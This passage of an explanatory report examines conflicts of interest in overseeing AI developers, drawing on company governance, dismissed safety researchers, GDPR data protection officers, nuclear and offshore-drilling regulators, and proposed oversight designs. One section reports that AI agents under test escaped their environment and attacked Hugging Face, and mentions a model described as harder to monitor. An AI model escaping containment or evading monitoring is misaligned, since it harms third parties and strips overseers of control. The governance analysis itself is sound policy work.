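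The founders' control can also make it easier to stop a model. A single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors who dislike a delay can't outvote them. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The arrangement would also protect a reckless leadership from investors who wanted more caution.

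Employees' shares can also weaken a board's authority. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME. The board had not tried to stop a model, and staff may have supported Altman for reasons other than money, but the episode shows that a board can have the formal right to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it.

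The cost of delaying a model is hard to estimate, because a company can keep selling its existing ones. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. A six-week delay that reduced sales by 5% while it lasted would cost about $390 million. That is a small amount for a company with $131 billion in hand, though the delay would cost more if customers switched permanently to a competitor. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it needs sales to keep growing for years.

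The pressure differs between companies. Anthropic filed for its listing in October 2026, while OpenAI has postponed its own until 2027, according to Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026). SpaceX had already sold shares to the public. A listing lets employees sell their shares more easily and gives those shares a daily market price. Safety staff who own shares will then see how the market reacts to a delay they recommended.

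### When the seller writes the safety report

The companies that sell these models also write the main reports on how dangerous they are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian law and a European code of practice on managing severe risks. Such rules require developers to explain their methods, but developers still carry out most of the assessments themselves. This leaves room for bias even if everyone is honest, as it does when developers score their own models.

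Organisations that act as outside reviewers for Anthropic can't have a financial interest in the company. Neither can the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their reporting line. These people also can't have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The executives who approve the report own shares in Anthropic, so they could not meet these conditions.

Some of the staff who work on the policy could not either. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, wrote that Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic to work on the policy and reported to Kaplan. Karnofsky was still a natural choice to help write it, given his long experience with risks from AI.

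The timing also limits what a reviewer can do. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers after the two executives approve it and within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. It asks for public comments within 30 days. A critical review could embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but would often come too late to affect the current one. Anthropic has said it will try to move the review earlier. For now, it must commission a review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers highly capable models and its public version leaves out important information.

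Lichtenberg notes that the filing for the listing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Both may be right, because a company selling shares must warn investors about serious risks but also has a reason to sound like a normal business.

Developers do sometimes publish bad news about their own models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra described the model as harder to monitor. Two days before the release, OpenAI's chief scientist had said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. The report did not keep the model off the market.

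### Did OpenAI break up its preparedness team?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

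OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, published its article before asking OpenAI for comment, which it later acknowledged was a mistake.

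In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people are still a team. That could matter if a danger combined two subjects, such as a model breaking into a laboratory's computers to obtain biological data. Jain's position could allow her to coordinate their work, if she had the time and staff. Specialists who work closely with the model's builders might also notice problems sooner.

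OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of its own listing. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that the company wanted weaker oversight. Comparing the team's assessments before and after July, including how often its members recommended a delay, would give better evidence.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three replied in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

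In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking a story to the press and gave their own accounts of the other matters. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been negotiating commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said that board members and senior executives knew about this. Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the company to remove the access, had opened a sensitive message by accident, and had reported doing so within minutes.

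OpenAI and the researchers disagree mainly about what the rules were. OpenAI called its policies clear, but the researchers said staff were still developing them during an unprecedented investigation. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had clear general rules on confidentiality but no settled rules for working with evaluators after an accident. Outsiders would need to see the policies as they stood at the time, and any approvals the researchers had received, to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

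Koch and his co-authors treat the dismissals as evidence that companies can't police themselves. They quote Balesni, who says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch and his co-authors help whistleblowers, and at least one of them had worked at a frontier developer, so they approach the case with a point of view. But OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, and a safety researcher who breaks a security rule can also cause harm.

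The dismissals could discourage other employees even if justified. The researchers feared that former colleagues would no longer know what they could safely say to outsiders. An anonymous staff survey, like the one Boeing gave its authorised representatives, could show how common this fear was.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman supported giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced its first programme, in which staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and training processes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of what Altman had promised.

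Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messaging system, where an assessor might learn about a problem that managers hadn't thought to mention. Apollo Research, one of the four, said it may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

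This rule could discourage the employees the assessors most need to hear from. Before the *Challenger* launch, managers at Marshall decided not to tell their superiors about the engineers' objection. An employee at OpenAI who thinks a manager is hiding a danger might not want the company to know they had talked to an assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its head of assurance for frontier models, Lama Ahmad, said the access already included some of its researchers' most sensitive tools. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and seek official statements about what they have learned informally. A gradual start also has practical advantages, since unlimited access to messages could expose private information or make staff write less openly.

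Even limited access may show an assessor more than a published report would. According to NPR, an outside report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research made others worry about how quickly developers were automating the work. But an assessor can only give others better information, and someone else still has to decide whether to stop the model.

### Staff who wanted a slower pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to Korbak and his colleagues, 394 of the signatories, about a third, worked at OpenAI. Many of the signatories probably owned shares or hoped to, so the letter is good evidence that a financial interest doesn't prevent people from calling for restraint.

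Employees' signatures on a statement supporting a common slowdown are only limited evidence that they would stop a model at their own company. A company that slowed down alone might permanently lose customers to faster competitors, a risk it would not face if every developer slowed down. An employee could therefore sincerely support a common slowdown and still argue against delaying their company's next release. The signatories also chose to sign, so they may not represent their colleagues.

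Anthropic has, however, delayed models on its own. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said the company held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the pause Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 will delay the company's next frontier model by six weeks, or longer if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The announcement came a month after Mowshowitz had read the company's filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown.

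Delaying a model's release can also benefit a company commercially, since calling the model too powerful to release advertises its power, and customers may prefer a careful supplier. But a company that wanted only publicity could get it more cheaply than by holding back a product for months.

It matters more that the chief executive announced the delay himself. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. Anthropic's delay is evidence that its chief executive was willing, but it can't show whether Kaplan or the trustees could have imposed a delay if he had objected. No developer appears to have publicly described a case in which its overseers stopped a release against the chief executive's wishes.

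### What outsiders can't see

Such a case may have happened in private. OpenAI doesn't routinely publish the Safety Advisory Group's advice on each release or how often its leaders reject that advice. OpenAI announced that the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the assessment of its o1 model in 2024, but outsiders don't know what the committee's members said to each other. Anthropic publishes a version of each Risk Report, but the public can't tell whether the officer asked for changes before approving it or whether he and Amodei disagreed.

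The public also can't see most safety employees' shareholdings or bonus criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether a company rewards its overseers for on-time launches. Two researchers with the same title and salary may stand to lose very different amounts from a delay.

Companies also control much of what outsiders learn about accidents. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only after the victim had announced the breach, and that outside investigators found at least one other incident weeks after it happened. Altman conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. An organisation that is attacked can report it, but if a chief executive refuses a safety officer's request for a delay, the public may never find out unless somebody inside the company tells them.

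## Structural safeguards and what they cost

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. The officer, who may be an employee or an outside contractor, advises on the handling of personal data, monitors whether the organisation obeys data protection law, and may have to give the chief executive unwelcome advice. Legislators expected officers to have other work as well, so Article 38(6) allows other duties but requires the organisation to ensure that they don't cause a conflict of interest.

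The rest of Article 38 protects the officer's independence. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the monitoring, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it, and the officer must report directly to the highest level of management. But managers who disagree with the officer's advice can go ahead anyway, because the officer has no authority to stop them.

### Which second jobs the law forbids

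An employee of X-FAB, a chip manufacturer in Dresden, chaired its works council, which represents the staff. From 2015 he was also the data protection officer for X-FAB and several related companies. The companies removed him from that post in December 2017, at the request of a regional data protection regulator, and he sued to keep it. Two German courts ruled in his favour, and the Federal Labour Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what counts as a conflict.

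In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a data protection officer can in principle hold other jobs, but can't have duties that involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer has to review those decisions independently. National courts must assess the circumstances of each case, including the organisation's structure. The court added that national protection against dismissal must not keep an officer with such a conflict in post. A dishonest employer could exploit this by inventing a conflict to remove an awkward officer, though in this case a regulator requested the dismissal.

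The German court then ruled for X-FAB. According to the court's summary, Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023), a works council decides which personal data to request from the employer and how to use them, and its chair represents the council. The chair at X-FAB spoke for the staff and had no obvious reason to flatter the company. His conflict was that, as data protection officer, he would have had to check decisions he had helped to make. The judges did not decide whether an ordinary council member could hold the post.

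In April 2020 the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 for a similar arrangement, in which its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and internal audit, according to AKD's *The Belgian Data Protection Authority fines Proximus for DPO’s conflicting functions* (2020). Proximus argued that he only gave advice in those other roles. CMS's *Data Protection Officers Avoiding a Conflict of Interest* reports the authority's reply that anyone who runs a department decides how it uses personal data. The authority accepted that the conflict was unintentional but found serious negligence.

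The Berlin authority fined an online retailer €525,000 in 2022 because its data protection officer was also managing director of two companies that handled its customer service and orders, so he was monitoring his own work. According to Berlin DPA's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022), the retailer had kept him in post for almost a year after a warning. The fine, which was not yet final at the time, made up nearly three-quarters of the total value of fines the authority issued that year, according to figures reported by DataGuidance.

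None of these officers worked in sales. European guidance lists the head of marketing among the posts likely to conflict with the officer's, but mainly because that person decides how to use customers' data. A shuttle attendant doesn't decide how the shuttle is designed, so a rule that copied this test literally would allow the attendant to both supervise the shuttle and promote it. The CJEU also used a broader formula, under which an officer can't be given tasks that "could impair the execution" of the monitoring. Legislators who wanted to deal with promotion would do better to copy that formula.

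### The rule in practice

National regulators surveyed data protection officers and their employers across Europe, and their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, published the results (EDPB, 2024). In the median country, only 46% of the officers worked full time and 34% served several organisations. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents said their officer belonged to the highest level of management. In the median country, 17% said the officer took part in decisions about processing personal data, a role close to the one the CJEU had just ruled out.

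Reporting lines were often weak too. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said that nobody expected the officer to report to top management, although the law requires it. One regulator warned that officers without their own budget might hesitate to criticise an employer who could cut their funding. NASA's safety staff similarly depended on the shuttle programme for money.

At most 4.35% of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. That is encouraging, but most respondents were the employers. Some regulators also found that managers generally followed their officers' advice. The survey didn't compare how well organisations with and without conflicted officers protected people's data, so we can't tell how much harm the conflicts did. It shows that many employers will combine the roles despite risking a fine of up to €10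 million or 2% of their turnover, whichever is higher.

### Europe's rules for AI overseers

The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent of Article 38(6) for the people who oversee AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their tendency to over-rely on it, ignore its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

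Neither article mentions the overseer's other duties, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own staffing. A hospital could therefore have one enthusiastic radiologist both promote and oversee a diagnostic tool. If promoting the tool left the radiologist too busy to check it, the hospital might still break the law, but a regulator would have to prove that the oversight had failed, whereas under the GDPR the conflict itself is the offence.

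The Act sometimes requires more overseers without requiring all of them to be separate from the system's operators. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A recital, one of the Act's explanatory notes, says that one of the two may be the person operating the system.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They won't apply directly to road shuttles, because the Act leaves vehicles to separate safety laws.

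A code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes much closer to the GDPR's rule. Under its safety chapter, developers should allocate responsibility for severe risks throughout the company. The code recommends that executives who run research and products be responsible for managing the risks those activities create, and that at least one other executive, with no responsibility for research or product development, support and monitor that work. It also calls for incentives and enough independence to encourage unbiased assessments.

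| Rule | Whom it covers | Other duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 38(6) | Data protection officers | Allowed unless they create a conflict of interest | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People who oversee high-risk systems | Not mentioned | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI code | The executive who monitors severe risks | Must not run research or product development | Legal duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

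Signing the code is voluntary, and a signatory may use a different arrangement if it can show that it meets the same commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Jared Kaplan is both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. Holding both posts doesn't obviously fit the recommended arrangement, although the company may have named someone else as its monitoring executive.

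### Splitting a government agency

Government agencies have had double roles too. In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and making it safe. The commission tried to separate the two roles internally, and from 1961 its regulatory staff had their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners. But the division that developed reactors still controlled the safety research, and it favoured work on a new type of reactor over questions the regulators wanted answered.

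In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that mechanical faults had started the accident and human errors had made it much worse. It also found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the old commission and presumably kept their habits.

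Other critics have accused the NRC of excessive caution. A regulator with no promotional role gets the blame for an accident but little credit for cheap electricity, so it may require too many studies. The NRC authorised no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand explain much of that. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The following year the president dismissed a commissioner four years before his term was due to end, so even having its own building, budget and law does not guarantee that a regulator will stay independent.

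The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced safety on their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill. A national commission blamed the blowout on management failures at BP and its contractors. It also criticised the regulator for lacking money and technical skill and for prioritising revenue.

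The Interior Department replaced the service with separate organisations for leasing, safety and revenue. This removed the most obvious conflict, because the safety inspectors no longer worked for an agency that gained from more drilling. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau still relied on investigation and enforcement procedures from before the disaster. The auditors had also found that the department struggled to hire and keep petroleum engineers because oil companies paid them more, a problem that dividing the agency did not address.

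Separating the two roles doesn't remove personal conflicts either. Shortly after the explosion, the department's inspector general reported that an inspector had checked a company's platforms while negotiating a job there. The same could happen at a safety bureau with no revenue targets, so it would still need rules on recusal and on staff moving to industry.

### An AI regulator in the Commerce Department

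The United States is creating a similar arrangement. CAISI, which tests advanced models for the US government, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. When the department renamed CAISI in 2025, it asked the centre both to evaluate security risks and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The department also runs a programme to promote American AI exports.

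Three bills would add a regulator to the same department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that all three would set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of that Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

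Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a release, so the secretary might have to stop a model shortly after urging foreign governments to buy it. This conflict would not make a bad decision inevitable, since the department already restricts some exports while promoting others. An existing team of evaluators could also start sooner than a new agency. But the history of the Atomic Energy Commission suggests that, besides their own director, the evaluators would need their own research budget, a right to publish their findings before the secretary decides, and a rule that the secretary must explain any decision to overrule them.

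The bills also differ on who does the testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), the MONITOR Act's sponsor, supported "truly independent monitors within the AI companies". Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The independence of all these assessors will depend partly on who chooses and pays them, as it did for the auditors in Gujarat.

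The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. It also warns that the effectiveness of a requirement to pass a test before release is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. An understaffed regulator would have to delay safe models or approve some it had barely examined.

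In a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asks Congress to require independent audits and to let the government, not the companies, set the standards. That would reduce the companies' conflict of interest, but the government would still have one if the same department set the standards and sold the technology abroad.

The EU's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission also gave it the task of encouraging European companies to develop and use AI. Since most of the largest developers are American, this second role could make it lenient towards a European model or strict towards a foreign competitor. There is no published evidence of either. The Commission could reduce the risk by giving enforcement to a unit with a separate head and budget, though a single office lets the people who write guidance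 for companies learn from the people who investigate them.

### Three lines inside a company

Banks and other large companies often organise oversight according to the **three lines model**, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line consists of the people who run the business and manage its risks day to day. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of the chief executive.

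Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has proposed applying the three lines of defense model to AI developers. The research and product teams would be the first line, and risk and safety specialists the second. Internal auditors, the third line, would check whether the company's tests could detect a dangerous AI model and whether anyone had acted on earlier findings.

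This helps to show where a safety team has a conflict. A researcher who builds a filter to stop a model from helping with weapons belongs to the first line, even if their job title includes "safety". They shouldn't make the final decision on whether the filter works. At many developers, one team probably both builds and tests the filter because few people have the skills, but a colleague who didn't build it could still sign off on the test.

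Schuett argues in a separate paper that frontier developers need an internal audit function because it could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of risk and take reports from whistleblowers. He admits that it would slow the company down, that senior managers could capture it, and that it would depend on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Auditors who know accounting but not machine learning could confirm that a team had completed every form without noticing that the tests were too easy.

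Experience in banking supports his caution. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the standing to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. The lines can also merge at the top, as in the Proximus case, where one executive ran compliance, risk management and internal audit. Few people in the company could have told him that his department's checks were poor.

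### A design for a shuttle

Suppose a town runs an automated shuttle whose safety operator also acts as a guide and earns a bonus for good passenger ratings. The town could change the job as follows.

| Measure | Route it blocks | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| A separate host, or silent periods | Attention | Sleepiness and over-reliance |
| No passenger ratings in the operator's pay | Incentives | Managers may still favour popular operators |
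| A colleague classifies doubtful incidents | Judgement | The operator may not report every incident |
| A right to stop without permission or penalty | Authority | Controls that are missing or out of reach |
| Planted faults | None, but they measure attention | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |

A host solves the attention problem most completely but is also the most expensive option. If the shuttle runs 12 hours a day for 300 days a year, a host on $20 an hour costs $72,000 a year in wages alone. With 100 passengers a day, that adds $2.40 to the cost of each trip. A host who worked only the four busiest hours would cost $24,000. Much of the passenger work that Knightley and Avis listed happens during boarding, so the town could also put the host at the main stop to answer questions for several shuttles.

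Silent periods, modelled on the sterile cockpit rule, cost almost nothing. The town would need a sign so that passengers don't mistake the silence for rudeness. On a route with hazards everywhere, the operator should not talk while the shuttle is moving, and a recording could explain why it sometimes brakes suddenly.

The town can easily replace the operator's bonus with a plain salary and give the passenger ratings to the host's manager, who can use them to improve the service. But if the same manager supervises both employees and talks about the ratings every week, the operator will still know that they matter to the boss. A safety manager should therefore decide the operator's pay and promotion.

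The operator must be able to stop the shuttle at once, without calling anyone. There is time to think before restarting, so after an unexplained stop the operator could be required to get agreement from a technician who isn't responsible for the timetable. The town should also check that the operator can reach the horn and the manual controls, which the attendant in Las Vegas could not reach.

If the town can afford only one change, the best choice depends on how the operator handles planted faults and has handled past incidents. An operator who misses many faults while talking needs a host to do the talking, or needs to work in silence. A host would make little difference if the operator notices faults but explains them away, in which case a colleague needs to classify them.

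### A design for a developer

A frontier developer can afford more separation, and its decisions usually take weeks instead of seconds. Here four measures deserve most of the attention.

| Measure | Route it mainly blocks | How the company could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety officer with no product duties | Attention and judgement | Withhold information or staff |
| Written stop criteria | Judgement | Set the thresholds too high |
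| Board control of the officer's pay and dismissal | Incentives and authority | Fill the board with people who want a launch |
| A channel to an outside body | Authority | Discourage people from using it |

The officer would have no responsibility for research, sales or public relations, and would not speak at product launches. Product teams would still supply the evidence and argue for release. Owning shares in the company would bring the conflict back, so the officer should sell any shares before starting and receive a higher salary to make up for the loss.

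The company should write its stop criteria before training ends, because they are a form of preset pass mark. The criteria should also state what happens if a test isn't finished in time and who has the burden of proof. If the officer and the chief executive disagree, or the evidence is incomplete, the release should wait until the board decides. The people who want the release would then have to show that the model is safe enough, whereas before the *Challenger* launch the people who wanted a delay had to show that launching was unsafe.

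The officer can't be independent of a chief executive who can cut their salary or dismiss them, so the board should control the officer's pay and dismissal. Under German data protection law, as the CJEU's judgment records, an employer can't normally dismiss a data protection officer for a year after they leave that post. A developer could also promise its safety officer this protection, which would give them time to find another job before the company could retaliate by dismissing them. Dismissal for serious misconduct should remain possible.

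Board control is a weak safeguard if the board has the same interest as the chief executive. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. OpenAI already has one, but a legal requirement would stop a company from abolishing an inconvenient committee. A committee can't stop staff from leaving, though. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to resign after the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. A safety committee that blocked a popular model might face similar pressure. This is another reason to publish the criteria early, so that employees know what they have agreed to work under.

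The outside channel matters when the officer or the board fails. It should lead to a regulator that must reply, and staff should not need the company's permission to use it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but its main protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A product engineer who noticed a danger by chance might have weaker protection. Companies would also need secure ways to share evidence, because a report about a dangerous model may contain information that would help someone misuse the model.

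This design would still allow the board to approve a release that the officer opposes. Giving the officer an absolute veto would prevent that, but it would make one person's mistakes final. The board could instead require itself to send the regulator a written explanation before any release that overrules the officer.

### What separation costs

The most serious drawback of separating oversight from promotion is lost expertise, so separation helps only if insiders share what they know with the independent overseer. To prevent a bad release, an overseer must notice the danger and object to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider who also promotes the model notices 90% of serious faults but objects to only 60% of those, while an independent officer notices 60% and objects to 90% of those. Each blocks 54% of the faults, so replacing the insider with the officer doesn't improve safety.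 If insiders have to share what they know, and the officer notices 80% as a result, the officer blocks 72%.

CMS describes a related dilemma for data protection officers. They need enough seniority for colleagues to listen to them, but a very senior person usually controls the activities they would review. AI developers have the same difficulty, because the people who best understand a new model have often helped build it, and someone who hasn't may lack the standing to stop it.

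Separation can also delay a warning. An engineer who sees a training run behaving strangely could lose hours explaining it to an officer who wasn't there. The remedy is to separate the power to stop a run from the power to restart it, as in the shuttle design. Any qualified engineer could pause the run, but only the officer could approve restarting it. This will produce some needless pauses, and the company must accept them without blaming the engineers, or the engineers will stop using the power.

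Safety staff may also become isolated if colleagues stop inviting them to meetings, and learn about problems only after decisions have been made. NASA's safety staff had little part in the argument over whether to launch *Challenger*, and the EDPB found that data protection officers most commonly reported to top management only once or twice a year. A right to attend design meetings would help. So would moving engineers into the safety office for a year or two, but those who expect to return to a product team may not want to offend their future manager. The company could reduce this pressure by letting them choose a different team when they return.

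Duplicate salaries matter more to a shuttle operator than to a frontier developer. An independent safety office of 20 people, at a total cost of $1 million each, would cost a developer $20 million a year. That is about 5% of the $390 million that a six-week delay might cost Anthropic on the earlier assumptions. The larger expense is therefore the delays the office might recommend. Whether a delay is wasteful depends on whether the model was dangerous, which often nobody will ever know.

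An overseer with no interest in the system's success may stop it too readily, as some critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. Delaying a medical tool can harm patients who would have benefited from it. Someone else should therefore make the case for release, with the same access to the person who decides. The criteria for a stop should also require the overseer to give reasons and say what evidence would be enough to lift it.

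### When an organisation is too small

A company with six employees can't have three lines of defense, a safety committee and a full-time officer, but it can still keep particular decisions away from people who promote the system. Its founder might both demonstrate the system to customers and monitor it. If one of those customers complains, a colleague who doesn't earn commission could decide instead of the founder whether the complaint describes a safety incident, using criteria the company wrote earlier.

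If everyone in the company has a stake in sales, someone outside it has to make the decision. CMS suggests an external data protection officer when no suitable insider is available, and small AI companies could similarly share a safety reviewer. But the EDPB heard from several regulators that external officers may take on too many clients. A reviewer who works 1,600 hours a year and has 40 clients can give each one a week a year. A contract should therefore guarantee a minimum number of hours and fast access in an emergency.

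Small companies could also review each other free of charge. If two companies swap reviewers, each has a reason to be lenient so that the other will be too. Three companies can weaken that incentive by reviewing in a circle, with A reviewing B, B reviewing C and C reviewing A. The companies would need to protect trade secrets, and direct competitors might be unwilling to take part.

Where even this is impractical, the company should at least pay the overseer a fixed salary, forbid promotional work during monitoring, and let the overseer stop the system without asking permission. It should also tell customers that the same person promotes and oversees the system. A customer such as a transit agency or hospital may be larger than the company and able to provide its own independent overseer. A customer that can't should limit the system to uses where a missed fault would do little harm.
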